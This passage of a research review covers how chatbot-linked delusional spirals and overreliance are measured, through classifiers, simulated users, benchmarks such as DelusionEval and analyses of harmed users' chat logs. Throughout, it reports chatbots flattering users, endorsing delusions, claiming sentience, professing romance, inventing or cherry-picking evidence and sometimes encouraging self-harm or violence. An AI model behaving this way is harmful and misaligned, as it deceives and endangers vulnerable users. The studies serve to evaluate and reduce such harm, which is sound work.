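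Treuer and Incze prefer to treat heavy chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction. The usual signs of such an addiction are preoccupation, a need for increasing use, loss of control, distress on stopping, and harm to the rest of the person's life. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports on an analysis of 334 online posts and comments in which users described several of these signs, including failed attempts to quit. But the researchers selected posts relevant to the problem, so their analysis can't show how common it is.

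Spending long hours with a chatbot or feeling strongly attached to it is not necessarily harmful. In work on AI companions summarised by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, Julian De Freitas distinguishes secure attachment from dysfunctional attachment, which can cause anxiety, for example when the companion responds inconsistently.

Researchers can track someone without settling this dispute. They can record distress when the chatbot is unavailable, failed attempts to cut down, and time spent with other people. These matter whether or not the bond counts as an attachment or an addiction, and they may change at different times.

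### An inventory of 28 message codes

The most detailed classifier for delusional conversations comes from a team led by researchers at Stanford. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. No one could read and label them all by hand, so the team built its inventory as follows:

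1. Five researchers read three complete logs and samples of others, and listed recurring themes. They also drew on clinical rating scales for psychosis.
2. The team labelled some messages by hand, had a language model label the same ones, and rewrote the definitions where the two disagreed. They went through three rounds of this and cut an initial 53 codes to 28.
3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read each message, along with the three before it, and scored how well it matched a code from 0 to 10.
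4. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes. For codes about harm, and a few others, the cut-off was 9, which produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases.

Ten of the codes apply to the user's messages and 18 to the chatbot's. The user codes include delusional thinking, romantic interest in the chatbot, isolation and suicidal thoughts. The chatbot codes include claiming to be sentient, explaining away counterevidence and telling the user that their ideas have historic importance. Separate codes for the two sides help researchers see which side introduced an idea.

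The score measures how clearly a message fits a code, not how serious the message is. If a user's scores for delusional thinking rise from 6 to 9, the user may just be stating the same belief more plainly.

To check the labels, the researchers judged 560 messages themselves, with three raters for each. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was .613 among the human raters and .566 between the model and the human majority, and the model matched the majority on 77.9% of messages. The model agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but the people often disagreed. The raters were all co-authors who knew the codebook, so outsiders might agree less.

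These averages combine codes with very different levels of agreement. Kappa between the model and humans was .886 for the chatbot claiming sentience and .028 for the chatbot expressing friendship, though each figure rests on only 20 messages. The sample was unusual because half of it consisted of messages the model had already flagged. In the randomly chosen half, the model flagged 49 messages, and the human majority rejected 30 of those flags. The model also missed 6 of the 25 messages that the majority judged to match.

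Two of the researchers reviewed every user message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts (85%) but only 82 of 133 flagged for violent thoughts (62%). This review removed false alarms but could not recover messages the model had missed, such as those that used a euphemism for suicide. The team did not review the chatbot's messages as thoroughly. In the validation sample, raters confirmed only 3 of 10 chatbot messages flagged for facilitating violence and 3 of 10 flagged for facilitating self-harm. Figures for how often chatbots encouraged violence are therefore less certain than figures for how often users expressed violent thoughts.

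Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read. They warn that it can't distinguish delusional logs from ordinary ones, because many of the codes, such as praise from the chatbot, also apply to harmless conversations.

The inventory has no code for harmful requests as such, and these are difficult to score because the harm often depends on context. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) gives a test case in which a user mentions losing a job and then asks for a list of bridges taller than 25 metres. Together these suggest suicidal intent, though either would be innocent alone. A classifier that reads only the last few messages would miss the connection if the user had mentioned the job loss a week earlier.

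### Fiction, role play and quotation

Moore and colleagues told the model to exclude anything that was not between the user and the chatbot. Otherwise, it could flag a novelist who asks for a murderer's confession or a worried sister who pastes in her brother's paranoid texts, though neither is violent or deluded. Under this rule, a love poem from the chatbot to the user counts as romantic interest, but a love poem that the chatbot drafts for the user to send to someone else does not. The code for delusional thinking requires apparently genuine belief, so it excludes jokes, stories, common religions and astrology. It also excludes sexual role play unless the user explicitly endorses a delusion, such as the chatbot being sentient.

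The model still made mistakes after many rounds of revision. It labeled "Roger that, Commander Data" as an expression of friendship by the chatbot. Such errors are more likely because the model is given only the last three messages, so lines from a story that the user set up fifty messages earlier can look sincere.

If researchers left out all role play, they would lose the period in which some users' false beliefs formed. One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character. Micky Small's chatbot also spoke as a persona. It would be better to keep role-play messages and label them as fiction, so that a reader can look for the point at which the user stops treating them that way.

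### Reliance and overreliance

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied conversations donated by users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They removed 41 transcripts that were purely role play, which left 114 from 110 adults. They defined emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, which may be harmless. It becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy. They listed 14 behaviors related to overreliance and, separately, 35 harms, to test whether the two occur together.

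Human coders found at least one of the behaviors in 63.2% of the transcripts but only 9.8% of users' messages. They found a harm in 10.5% of the transcripts. Five transcripts accounted for 61% of the messages that showed any of the behaviors.

The 63.2% is not the share of people who were overreliant. The two most common behaviors were sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, which included one user asking the chatbot about its "life as a spy". Coders applied the code for emotional dependence, defined as seeking comfort or support from the AI, 178 times in 16 transcripts. They found far fewer explicit signs of withdrawal from people or compulsive use, with five messages in which users felt no need to talk to other people and one that showed a compulsive return to the chatbot. None of the three language models tested as classifiers detected any of these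 six messages.

The models did better on the other 12 behaviors, but the test was easier than real use would be because one in five messages in each test set was a true example. In the full collection, only 16 of 12,726 user messages claimed an exclusive bond with the AI. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 127 false alarms, compared with 16 real cases.

The two lists also overlap, since "dependency" and "attachment" appear among the harms. Dependency was the harm that most often accompanied emotional dependence on the AI, and the two may partly be the same thing. Most of these logs also cannot show escalation. Among the 63 people whose logs had usable timestamps, the median history covered about two and a half hours.

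### From message labels to a trajectory

Morrin argues that safety tests should assess whole dialogues instead of only the last reply. Evaluators would report when signs of risk first appear, how the user's certainty shifts, and whether the chatbot's safety responses persist. They can apply the same approach to a user's whole record.

Ines, the invented user introduced earlier, went from no flagged conversations out of five to four out of five within a month. Suppose that over the next four weeks she has 4, 3, 1 and 0 flagged conversations, out of five each week. Five measures can summarise her trajectory.

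| Measure | Definition | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | First of two weeks in a row with at least 2 of 5 conversations flagged | Week 3 |
| Slope | Average weekly rise from the first week to the peak | 27 percentage points |
| Peak | Highest weekly share | 80%, in weeks 4 and 5 |
| Persistence | Number of weeks at or above the onset level | 4 |
| Recovery | First of two weeks in a row back below that level | Week 7 |

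Over the eight weeks, 15 of her 40 conversations were flagged. Another user could have the same total spread evenly, with no onset or recovery. The results depend on the threshold. If onset required 3 flagged conversations out of 5, it would move to week 4 and persistence would fall to three weeks. Researchers should therefore set the definitions before they look at the data. A slope can also mislead, because it implies steady change. Morrin notes that patients in psychotherapy often change suddenly, within or between sessions, and chatbot users might do the same.

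None of these measures shows what the person was thinking. Morrin points out that two people can write similar things in very different mental states, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. An apparent recovery might mean Ines feels better, or that she has stopped telling the chatbot about her beliefs. Morrin therefore proposes asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider counterevidence and how strongly they want to continue, and then following up on their sleep and behavior.

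### How false alarms add up

A classifier with a low error rate can still flag most heavy users by mistake. If it wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* harmless messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Harmless messages sent | Chance of a false flag at a 1% error rate | Chance of a false flag at a 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
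| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | 86% |

Checking each message for several things raises the chance of a false flag, just as checking more messages does. Applying ten codes to 200 messages means 2,000 checks, so even with an error rate of 0.1% per check, the chance of at least one false flag is 86%.

Heavy use can therefore look like escalation. If someone goes from 50 messages a month to 400 without changing what they write about, their false flags at the 1% rate will rise on average from one every two months to four a month. Heavy users will also seem to have an earlier onset. The first false flag comes after 100 messages on average, which takes ten days at ten messages a day but only one day at a hundred. Dividing flags by messages corrects the rising count but not the date of the first flag. For someone who writes little, the rate will also vary widely by chance.

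Real errors are not independent, because the same user habits keep triggering them. Suppose the 1% error rate comes entirely from one user in twenty, perhaps thriller writers, whose harmless messages are flagged 20% of the time. Only 5% of users would then have a false flag after 200 messages, but each would have about 40. If a writer started a thriller in March, their flags would rise suddenly and stay high, much like those of someone in real trouble. Requiring several flags before acting filters out scattered errors but not repeated ones like these, so someone has to read the messages.

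### Changing the classifier midway

Updating the classifier can make a user appear to change overnight. Suppose that 10% of a user's messages are delusional throughout the year. The old classifier catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it flags about 7% of all messages. The new one catches 90% and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, so the total rises to about 12% on the day of the update, and the user appears to have deteriorated sharply.

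Differences of this size are realistic. Nguyen and colleagues scored their classifiers with F1, a measure with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found. Three models with the same style of prompt scored .600, .737 and .829 at detecting messages in which users made the AI part of their identity. Changing the prompt or the cut-off can also shift the results.

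The safest remedy is to rescore a person's whole history with one version of the classifier, although this means keeping intimate conversations for longer. Nguyen and colleagues ran open models on their own computers to protect privacy, which also lets a team keep the same version for years. If old messages are no longer available, researchers can run both versions side by side for a few weeks and measure the difference. Even an unchanged classifier may become less accurate when the chatbot's writing style changes, so researchers need to check it against human judgement again after each major chatbot update.

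## What can simulated users show about chatbots and false beliefs?

A classifier can only score conversations people have already had. To test how a chatbot handles a false belief without putting anyone at risk, researchers replace the person with a simulated user. The simulated user has to write replies, unlike the sock puppets in the YouTube audits.

### A user who follows Bayes' rule

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, avoided the problem of writing replies by describing the user mathematically. Their user is unsure about a claim, for example that vaccines are dangerous. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. The claim is in fact false. Each round of conversation has four steps:

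1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time and says the opposite otherwise.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of favouring the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of favouring the false claim.
3. The chatbot reports one thing. With a fixed probability, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it accurately.
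4. The user updates her belief as if the report were an honest random pick.

Suppose she starts at 50% and says that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot reports evidence for this. Such evidence would turn up 3 times in 5 if the claim were true and 2 times in 5 if it were false, so Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by 1.5, from 1:1 to 3:2, or 60%. A second such report takes the odds to 9:4, or 69%. She passes 99%, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral, once she has received 12 more reports for the claim than against it. Each report for the claim also makes her more likely to voice the false belief again and get more support for it. The chatbot has no goal of persuading her, and if she had voiced the true belief first, the same process would probably have led her to the truth.

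The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates. Almost no simulated users spiralled with an honest chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic, because no real evidence reached them. Even a 10% sycophancy rate caused detectably more spirals than honesty. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every rate, so agreeing with users did harm beyond that of inventing evidence. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimated sycophancy rate of 50% to 70% for real chatbots. The 15% given earlier counts only the times a model gave up a correct answer.

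The researchers then tested two remedies. One was to stop the chatbot from inventing evidence, which reduced spirals but didn't end them, because the chatbot could still select which truths to report. A randomly picked piece of evidence supports the false belief 40% of the time, but at least one of the two pieces available to the chatbot supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and the chatbot can report that one when the user voices the belief. A user who keeps voicing it therefore hears mostly supporting evidence, all of it true, and takes it for a fair sample.

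The other remedy was to warn simulated users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, leaving them to estimate how often from its replies. Warned users spiralled much less at every sycophancy rate. At rates from 10% to 50%, they still spiralled more often than with an honest chatbot, but the risk fell at rates of 60% and above, where constant agreement was easy to notice. With both remedies together, users still spiralled more often than with an honest chatbot at rates of 20% and above. For warned users, the chatbot that reported only truths was more misleading than the one that invented evidence, probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy.

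The remaining risk for a warned user is small because someone who follows Bayes' rule and has a correct picture of her source can't often become very sure of something false. In this model, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible, she can reach 99% confidence in the false claim in at most about 1 conversation in 99. Warnings therefore work very well in the model, but the simulated user knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies, apart from how often it is sycophantic. No real user knows that much. Chandra and colleagues note that Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

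The model shows that mistaking a sycophantic chatbot for an honest source is enough to lead a person into a delusional spiral, even without illness or faulty logic. It doesn't show how often this happens. The simulated user has no friends, doctor or search engine to consult, and she starts out considering the claim as likely to be true as false, whereas most people would doubt an outlandish claim from the start. Chandra and colleagues found that more initial doubt made spirals rarer. In the model in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), sycophantic feedback systematically strengthens the user's initial leaning only above a critical threshold, whereas simulations of Chandra's model detected no safe level. Choosing between these models requires data from real people, such as the logs behind *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), where a model in which user and chatbot influence each other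 fitted better than a one-way model.

### Simulated users built from Reddit posts

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) used simulated users that write. Their "treatment group" was 1,166 people from an archive of Reddit posts who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling that the world is unreal. The control group came mostly from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. The researchers matched the groups statistically on posting volume, writing style and topics, which left 18,596 controls.

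To create each simulated user, the researchers gave a small language model, GPT-5-nano, five of one person's posts and told it to reply in that person's style. The simulated user then had a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5, LLaMA-8B or Qwen-8B. They generated 3,500 conversations in all.

The researchers scored each message with DelusionScore, which gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is delusion-related. A program converts the message into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a statistical formula calculates the probability from those numbers. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,500 posts from the treatment forums and 1,500 from the control forums. On posts they had not used for fitting, it found 88% of the delusion-related ones, and 94% of the posts it flagged were delusion-related.

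The table gives the average change in DelusionScore per turn. In the last column, the chatbot for treatment users also received the score of the user's latest message, with an instruction to respond accordingly.

| Chatbot | Treatment | Control | Treatment, chatbot given the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.013 | −0.019 |
| LLaMA-8B | +0.018 | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.012 | −0.017 |

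The treatment users' scores rose with all three chatbots, while the controls' scores fell. The rise was steepest in conversations about whether reality is real, where the chatbots tended to talk about philosophers and simulation theories.

The group names are misleading because the "treatment" is a history of posting in certain forums, and both groups talked to a chatbot. The gap between them shows whose language drifted, but not whether the chatbot caused it. A program imitating someone who constantly writes about unreality might have written about it more and more to anybody. The score is also open to doubt because the formula was trained to distinguish one set of forums from another. People who feel detached from their own bodies often know that this is a symptom, so a message can resemble a post from those forums without expressing a delusion. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that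 the score may partly reflect topic.

The last column is better evidence about the chatbot, because the simulated users were of the same kind and only the chatbot's instructions changed. When one user claimed that a site's moderators were secretly talking about him, the ordinary chatbot called this alarming and asked whether he had noticed other patterns. The chatbot with the score replied that it could not confirm what the moderators intended and offered to explain how moderation works, and replies like this reversed the trend.

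But the simulated user is a language model, and language models tend to go along with a change of subject. A frightened person might have kept insisting, or accused the chatbot of being part of the plot. Shimgekar and colleagues checked that their simulated users wrote like the people they imitated, but that doesn't establish that they would respond to disagreement as those people would.

### Four shapes of conversation

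*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of users. It combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might seek, such as confirmation of a belief or approval for a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 simulated users in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 conversations in total. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed. Another program rated each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

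For the clinical validation, 27 doctors rated 375 of the exchanges. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the program's and 0.41 with one another's, so the doctors agreed with the program about as much as they agreed with each other, though neither figure is high. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team also rated a third of the whole conversations and agreed with the program more closely than the doctors did. The doctors found 80% of the simulated users' messages plausible or genuine.

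Ratings generally worsened as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. To find common patterns, the researchers treated each conversation as a row of ten ratings and had an algorithm group similar rows. It produced four shapes:

- **Low risk:** the ratings hardly rose at all.
- **Gradual escalation:** they rose turn by turn.
- **Early escalation:** they jumped after the first turn and stayed high.
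- **Recovery:** they rose and then fell.

These shapes describe the chatbot's behavior. "Recovery" means that its replies became safer, but the simulated user may have remained just as deluded. The groups also overlap. On a measure of separation where 1 is perfect, four groups scored 0.32, barely better than three (0.31) or five (0.29). Stopping a conversation at the first serious failure hides any recovery that would have followed. The researchers first filled in the missing turns by repeating the last rating. When they continued the stopped conversations to ten turns, 83.5% kept the same shape.

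They also tested whether one safer reply could change the course of a conversation. They replaced the first reply rated 7 or higher out of 10 for concern, then let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies were about 0.4 points less concerning than in an unaltered copy of the same conversation. The improvement showed no clear sign of fading, but it was small, so a single correction is probably not enough once a chatbot has started to go wrong.

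### New replies to real histories

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), from the Stanford-led team behind the 28-code inventory, tested chatbots on real conversations instead of simulated users. The team took 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. Some excerpts tested more than one behaviour, which made 677 test histories. At each user message, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. A classifier scored the reply, and the researchers then discarded it, so the model saw only the original chatbot's replies at the next message.

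This method avoids the problem with replaying Micky Small's messages to a more cautious chatbot, because every message still follows from the ones before it. But the user never reacts to the new model.

The table shows how often several models displayed four of the sixteen behaviours, each measured on histories chosen for that behaviour. A high figure is good only in the last column.

| Source of the replies | Endorses delusion | Claims sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
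|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85% | 81% | 91% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 37% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 14% | 21% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 27% | 31% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (high reasoning) | 20% | 24% | 26% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 50% | 59% | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 66% | 72% | 37% |

All the models still showed some of the behaviours. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed delusions but still expressed romantic interest in about a fifth of its replies on the relevant histories. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions in 62% of its replies, compared with 48% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Developers have since released newer models.

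The first row is a poor baseline because the researchers picked these stretches for the original chatbot's bad behavior, so almost any new replies would look better. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies but endorsed delusions far less often when retested. Some of that drop comes from the selection, and some may come from ChatGPT features that the test left out, such as memory. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the retested GPT-4o, and 1% against 37% is still a very large improvement.

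Longer histories made GPT-5.4 less safe. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, it failed to discourage self-harm in 30% of replies with the usual history and in 41% with 350 earlier messages added. A model can also go wrong by treating a conversation as a story when the user may not see it that way. In one case, Qwen wrote in its reasoning that it "shouldn't claim I am actually sentient in a scientific sense", but that within the story it was alive through the user's love.

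### Distress with and without delusion

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots mishandle delusion in particular or distress in general. They wrote 30 characters based on 40 reported cases and had a language model play each one in pairs of 16-turn conversations. In both conversations of each pair, the user's distress grew on a fixed schedule, and the last four turns mentioned self-harm, suicide or harm to others. The user also held a delusion in only one of the two, for example that self-harm served a spiritual purpose.

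GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. Delusion also made some models less likely to suggest outside help. In the final four turns, OLMo-3-7B suggested it at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion but in only 22% of those with one. It still detected the user's distress. When the researchers told the models to rate it before replying, all of them gave nearly the same ratings with and without a delusion.

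Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse in DelusionEval, where it endorsed delusions in 12% of replies. The two teams used different scoring rules, but they also used different conversation histories. Aquilina's chatbots built up their own conversations from the start, while Moore's took over conversations in which another chatbot had already been agreeing with the user. A model may therefore continue a delusional spiral even if it rarely starts one.

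Aquilina and colleagues also had less success than Shimgekar and colleagues with a similar remedy. Telling a model to assess whether the user was delusional did not significantly reduce confirmation of delusions unless the model also wrote itself advice on how to reply. One likely reason is that the models had to make the assessment themselves, while Shimgekar's chatbots received a score from a separate program. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly labeled 62% of the non-delusional turns as delusional.

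### Users who get worse on schedule

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) wrote the user's whole side of each conversation in advance. Their 2,160 scripts follow the clinical stages of conditions such as addiction and psychosis, and they fed each script to four models one line at a time. In one script, a young girl called Mia begins by chatting about her puppy. By the end she is crying, her hands are shaking, and she threatens to smash her iPad if the chatbot doesn't come back.

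Mia writes this whatever the chatbot has told her. A classifier judged that 37% of all the replies it rated made the user's situation worse, but no reply could change a script. Its labels are therefore opinions about the quality of the replies and don't measure their effect on users. In the addiction scripts, for example, it judged that 72% of GPT-5's replies improved the situation, but every one of those users still ended up severely dependent.

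Scripted users also can't show how often real people get worse, because the designers decide how each scripted user changes. All of Archiwaranguprok's users deteriorate, and all of Aquilina's reach a crisis in the last four turns. The design can even affect whether a chatbot's replies get better or worse during a conversation. In Archiwaranguprok's scripts, three of the four models gave better replies as the symptoms became more explicit, at least up to the fourth stage. In Weilnhammer's audit, replies got worse over time. The model playing the user was told to draw out a failure but was not allowed to ask outright for methods of self-harm or violence, so it kept up the pressure while giving the chatbot fewer obvious warning signs.

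Simulated users that react to the chatbot are an improvement, but they react as a language model does. They also never close the app, switch to a rival or call a relative. Suppose a company replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5.4, and endorsement of delusions falls from 37% of replies to 1%. DelusionEval would give the same result whether many delusional spirals ended because the chatbot's agreement had been sustaining people's beliefs, or few ended because people kept their beliefs anyway or moved to a more agreeable chatbot.

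Simulated users are much more useful for comparing chatbots, because each chatbot can face the same kinds of user under the same conditions. Tests with quite different designs give similar rankings. Grok 4 did worst and Claude Sonnet 4.5 best in Weilnhammer's audit, and Grok 4.20 was among the worst in DelusionEval. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations between simulated suicidal users and the public versions of chatbots. Most other teams test the underlying models without the product built around them. Grok 4.3 again did badly, as did the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were the safest. Developers can act on such results without knowing how many users are at risk.

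Researchers could also test simulated users by giving them a real conversation up to the point where the chatbot first disagreed with the user, then comparing their next message with what the person actually wrote. The teams above checked whether their simulated users sounded realistic or showed the intended symptoms, but none reported checking whether they respond to disagreement as real people do.

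## What do the chat logs of people who were harmed show?

Simulated users can't show how a real person reacts when a chatbot agrees or argues with them, so researchers have also studied the logs of people who say a chatbot harmed them. Much of this work relies on the logs of 19 people, whose messages Moore and colleagues used to build their inventory of 28 codes.

### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

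Between September 2025 and January 2026, Moore and colleagues ran an online survey for people who felt that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. They advertised it on social media and by word of mouth, and journalists referred some participants. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. The team left out logs that were not in English or were hard to process. They also left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, which is why every log in the study contains delusional thinking.

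One person's log has 121,415 messages, 31% of the total, while five people supplied only one conversation each. Eleven of the logs are dated and cover between 346 and 1,006 days, which is long enough to show a lasting change. But the main results pool each person's messages regardless of date, so they show what the conversations contained but not when anyone got worse.

The team's short summaries of each log give some indication of how the conversations changed over time. One user first asked for career advice, moved on to spirituality and romance, and then started planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another user, discussing whether AI is sentient, offered articles and accounts from acquaintances as counterevidence. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that discovering something hidden had put them in danger. One person died by suicide while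 messaging the chatbot.

The table gives some of the main frequencies. Each percentage is an average of the users' individual rates, so each user counts equally, however much they wrote.

| What the message did | Sender | Average share of that sender's messages | Users with at least five such messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | Chatbot | 65.0% | 19 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | Chatbot | 37.5% | 19 |
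| Endorsed a delusion | Chatbot | 29.4% | 19 |
| Claimed or implied that the chatbot is sentient | Chatbot | 21.2% | 18 |
| Expressed romantic interest | Chatbot | 9.1% | 14 |
| Showed delusional thinking | User | 15.5% | 18 |
| Expressed romantic interest | User | 5.8% | 15 |
| Expressed isolation | User | 1.6% | 16 |

Romantic messages came disproportionately from the longest logs. They made up 9.1% of the chatbot's messages to the average user, but more than a fifth of all chatbot messages in the collection.

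The chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as the users did. But a chatbot's replies are usually much longer than a user's messages, so each one has more chances to be labeled as endorsing a delusion. The difference therefore doesn't show that the chatbots led the users into delusion.

### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 confirmed messages and violent thoughts in 82. Within three messages of a suicidal thought, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time. It encouraged or assisted self-harm 9.9% of the time (about seven cases).

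In one sentence of the results, the paper gives 17% as the share of cases in which chatbots encouraged violence, but the introduction and a figure caption give a third. According to the caption, chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in 33.3% of cases and discouraged them in 16.7%, and the summary by Moore and colleagues on the project's website repeats both figures. The 17% is almost certainly a mistake and seems to be the figure for discouragement.

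A third of 82 is about 27 cases, but that number is uncertain because most of the sampled flags for encouraging or discouraging violence failed the human check. Only two of the 19 users expressed violent thoughts in five or more messages, so the figure may mostly reflect how chatbots responded to two people.

### Do romantic messages prolong conversations?

Moore and colleagues also tested whether certain messages predict a longer conversation. For each code, they fitted this equation to the messages:

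ln(messages remaining) = *a* + *b* × (1 if the message has the code, 0 if not) + *c* × (fraction of the conversation completed)

The quantity e*ᵇ* is the number of messages remaining after a message with the code, divided by the number remaining after a message without it at the same relative point in a conversation. This ratio was above 2 for messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot. After chatbot messages that claimed sentience, the remaining conversation was apparently more than 50% longer, though the paper's wording ("more than 50% as long") is unclear.

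The analysis shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, but it can't show that a chatbot keeps people talking by professing love. Once the equation accounts for a message's relative position, the number of messages remaining depends only on the conversation's total length. At the halfway point, for example, a 100-message conversation has 50 messages left and a 1,000-message conversation has 500. Romance may prolong conversations, or long conversations may have more time to become romantic. The equation also doesn't distinguish between users, so a few people who had both romances and very long conversations could produce the result by themselves.

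A better test would compare the same user's conversations that reached, say, 50 messages, and check whether those with a romantic message in the first 50 lasted longer.

### Four pathways of influence

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, many of the same researchers used these logs to estimate how strongly users and chatbots influence each other. They needed only the order of the messages and a label for each one, showing whether the classifier judged that it endorsed a delusion. Their model works as follows:

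1. Each delusional message adds one unit, called an impulse, to a running total of influence.
2. The total shrinks by a fixed proportion every time the party under influence sends a message.
3. The model multiplies the total by a strength and adds the result to the log-odds that this party's next message will be delusional.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. The model keeps a separate total for each of four pathways. A half-life is the number of turns the influenced party takes before half of the influence disappears. The last two columns, calculated from the team's estimates, show how much a single delusional message multiplies the odds of a later one.

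| Pathway | Strength | Half-life, in turns | Effect on the odds at the next message | Effect on the odds at the third message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on user ("belief reinforcement") | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.1 |
| User on chatbot ("belief mirroring") | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.1 |
| User on self ("belief entrenchment") | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on itself ("self-consistency maintenance") | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 |

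The chatbot's influence on the user has a strength of 1.25 and a decay rate of 0.86, so a fraction e^−0.86, or 0.42, remains after each user turn. If the chatbot sends one delusional message, 0.42 of a unit remains when the user next writes. Multiplying this by the strength gives 0.53, and e^0.53 is 1.7, so the odds that the user's message is delusional rise by 70%. A typical user in the model has a 5% chance of writing a delusional message when nothing delusional has come before, and this rises to 8%. At the user's following message, 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.18 of a unit remains and the chance falls to 6%.

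Users affect chatbots strongly but briefly. Nearly four-fifths of a user's influence has decayed by the time the chatbot replies, so the users' strength of 5.68, more than four times the chatbot's 1.25, overstates their effect.

The influence of delusional messages builds up when new ones arrive before the effect of earlier ones has faded, and this matters most for the effect of the chatbot's own messages on its later replies. Under the team's average estimates, a chatbot has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion when nothing delusional has come before. After a long unbroken run of delusional replies, the chance of another is about 80%, even if the user has written nothing delusional. One sensible reply lowers it only to about 60%. In the actual conversations, the chatbot's own earlier messages added an average of 1.09 to its log-odds of endorsing a delusion. The other three pathways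 each added between 0.24 and 0.39.

This agrees with the results of DelusionEval, the test built from similar logs, where models continued spirals they might rarely have started. It may also help explain why a single safer reply made so little difference in Weilnhammer's audit. The researchers conclude that developers should test both whether a chatbot avoids harmful replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

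But the chatbot may only appear to be influenced by its own earlier replies. A user who keeps asking about the same cosmic theory, or who has stored an instruction for the chatbot to play a prophet, will tend to get one delusional reply after another whether or not the model is copying its earlier words. Researchers could test this without involving users by rewriting the chatbot's earlier replies in a real log, leaving everything else unchanged, and generating the next reply many times.

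### Evidence that the influence runs both ways

The researchers compared their model with a version that removed the chatbot's influence on the user, so that the chatbot could echo the user's delusions but not strengthen them. The full model fitted the data better. Its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed labels, was −128,698.67, compared with −130,192.91 for the reduced version.

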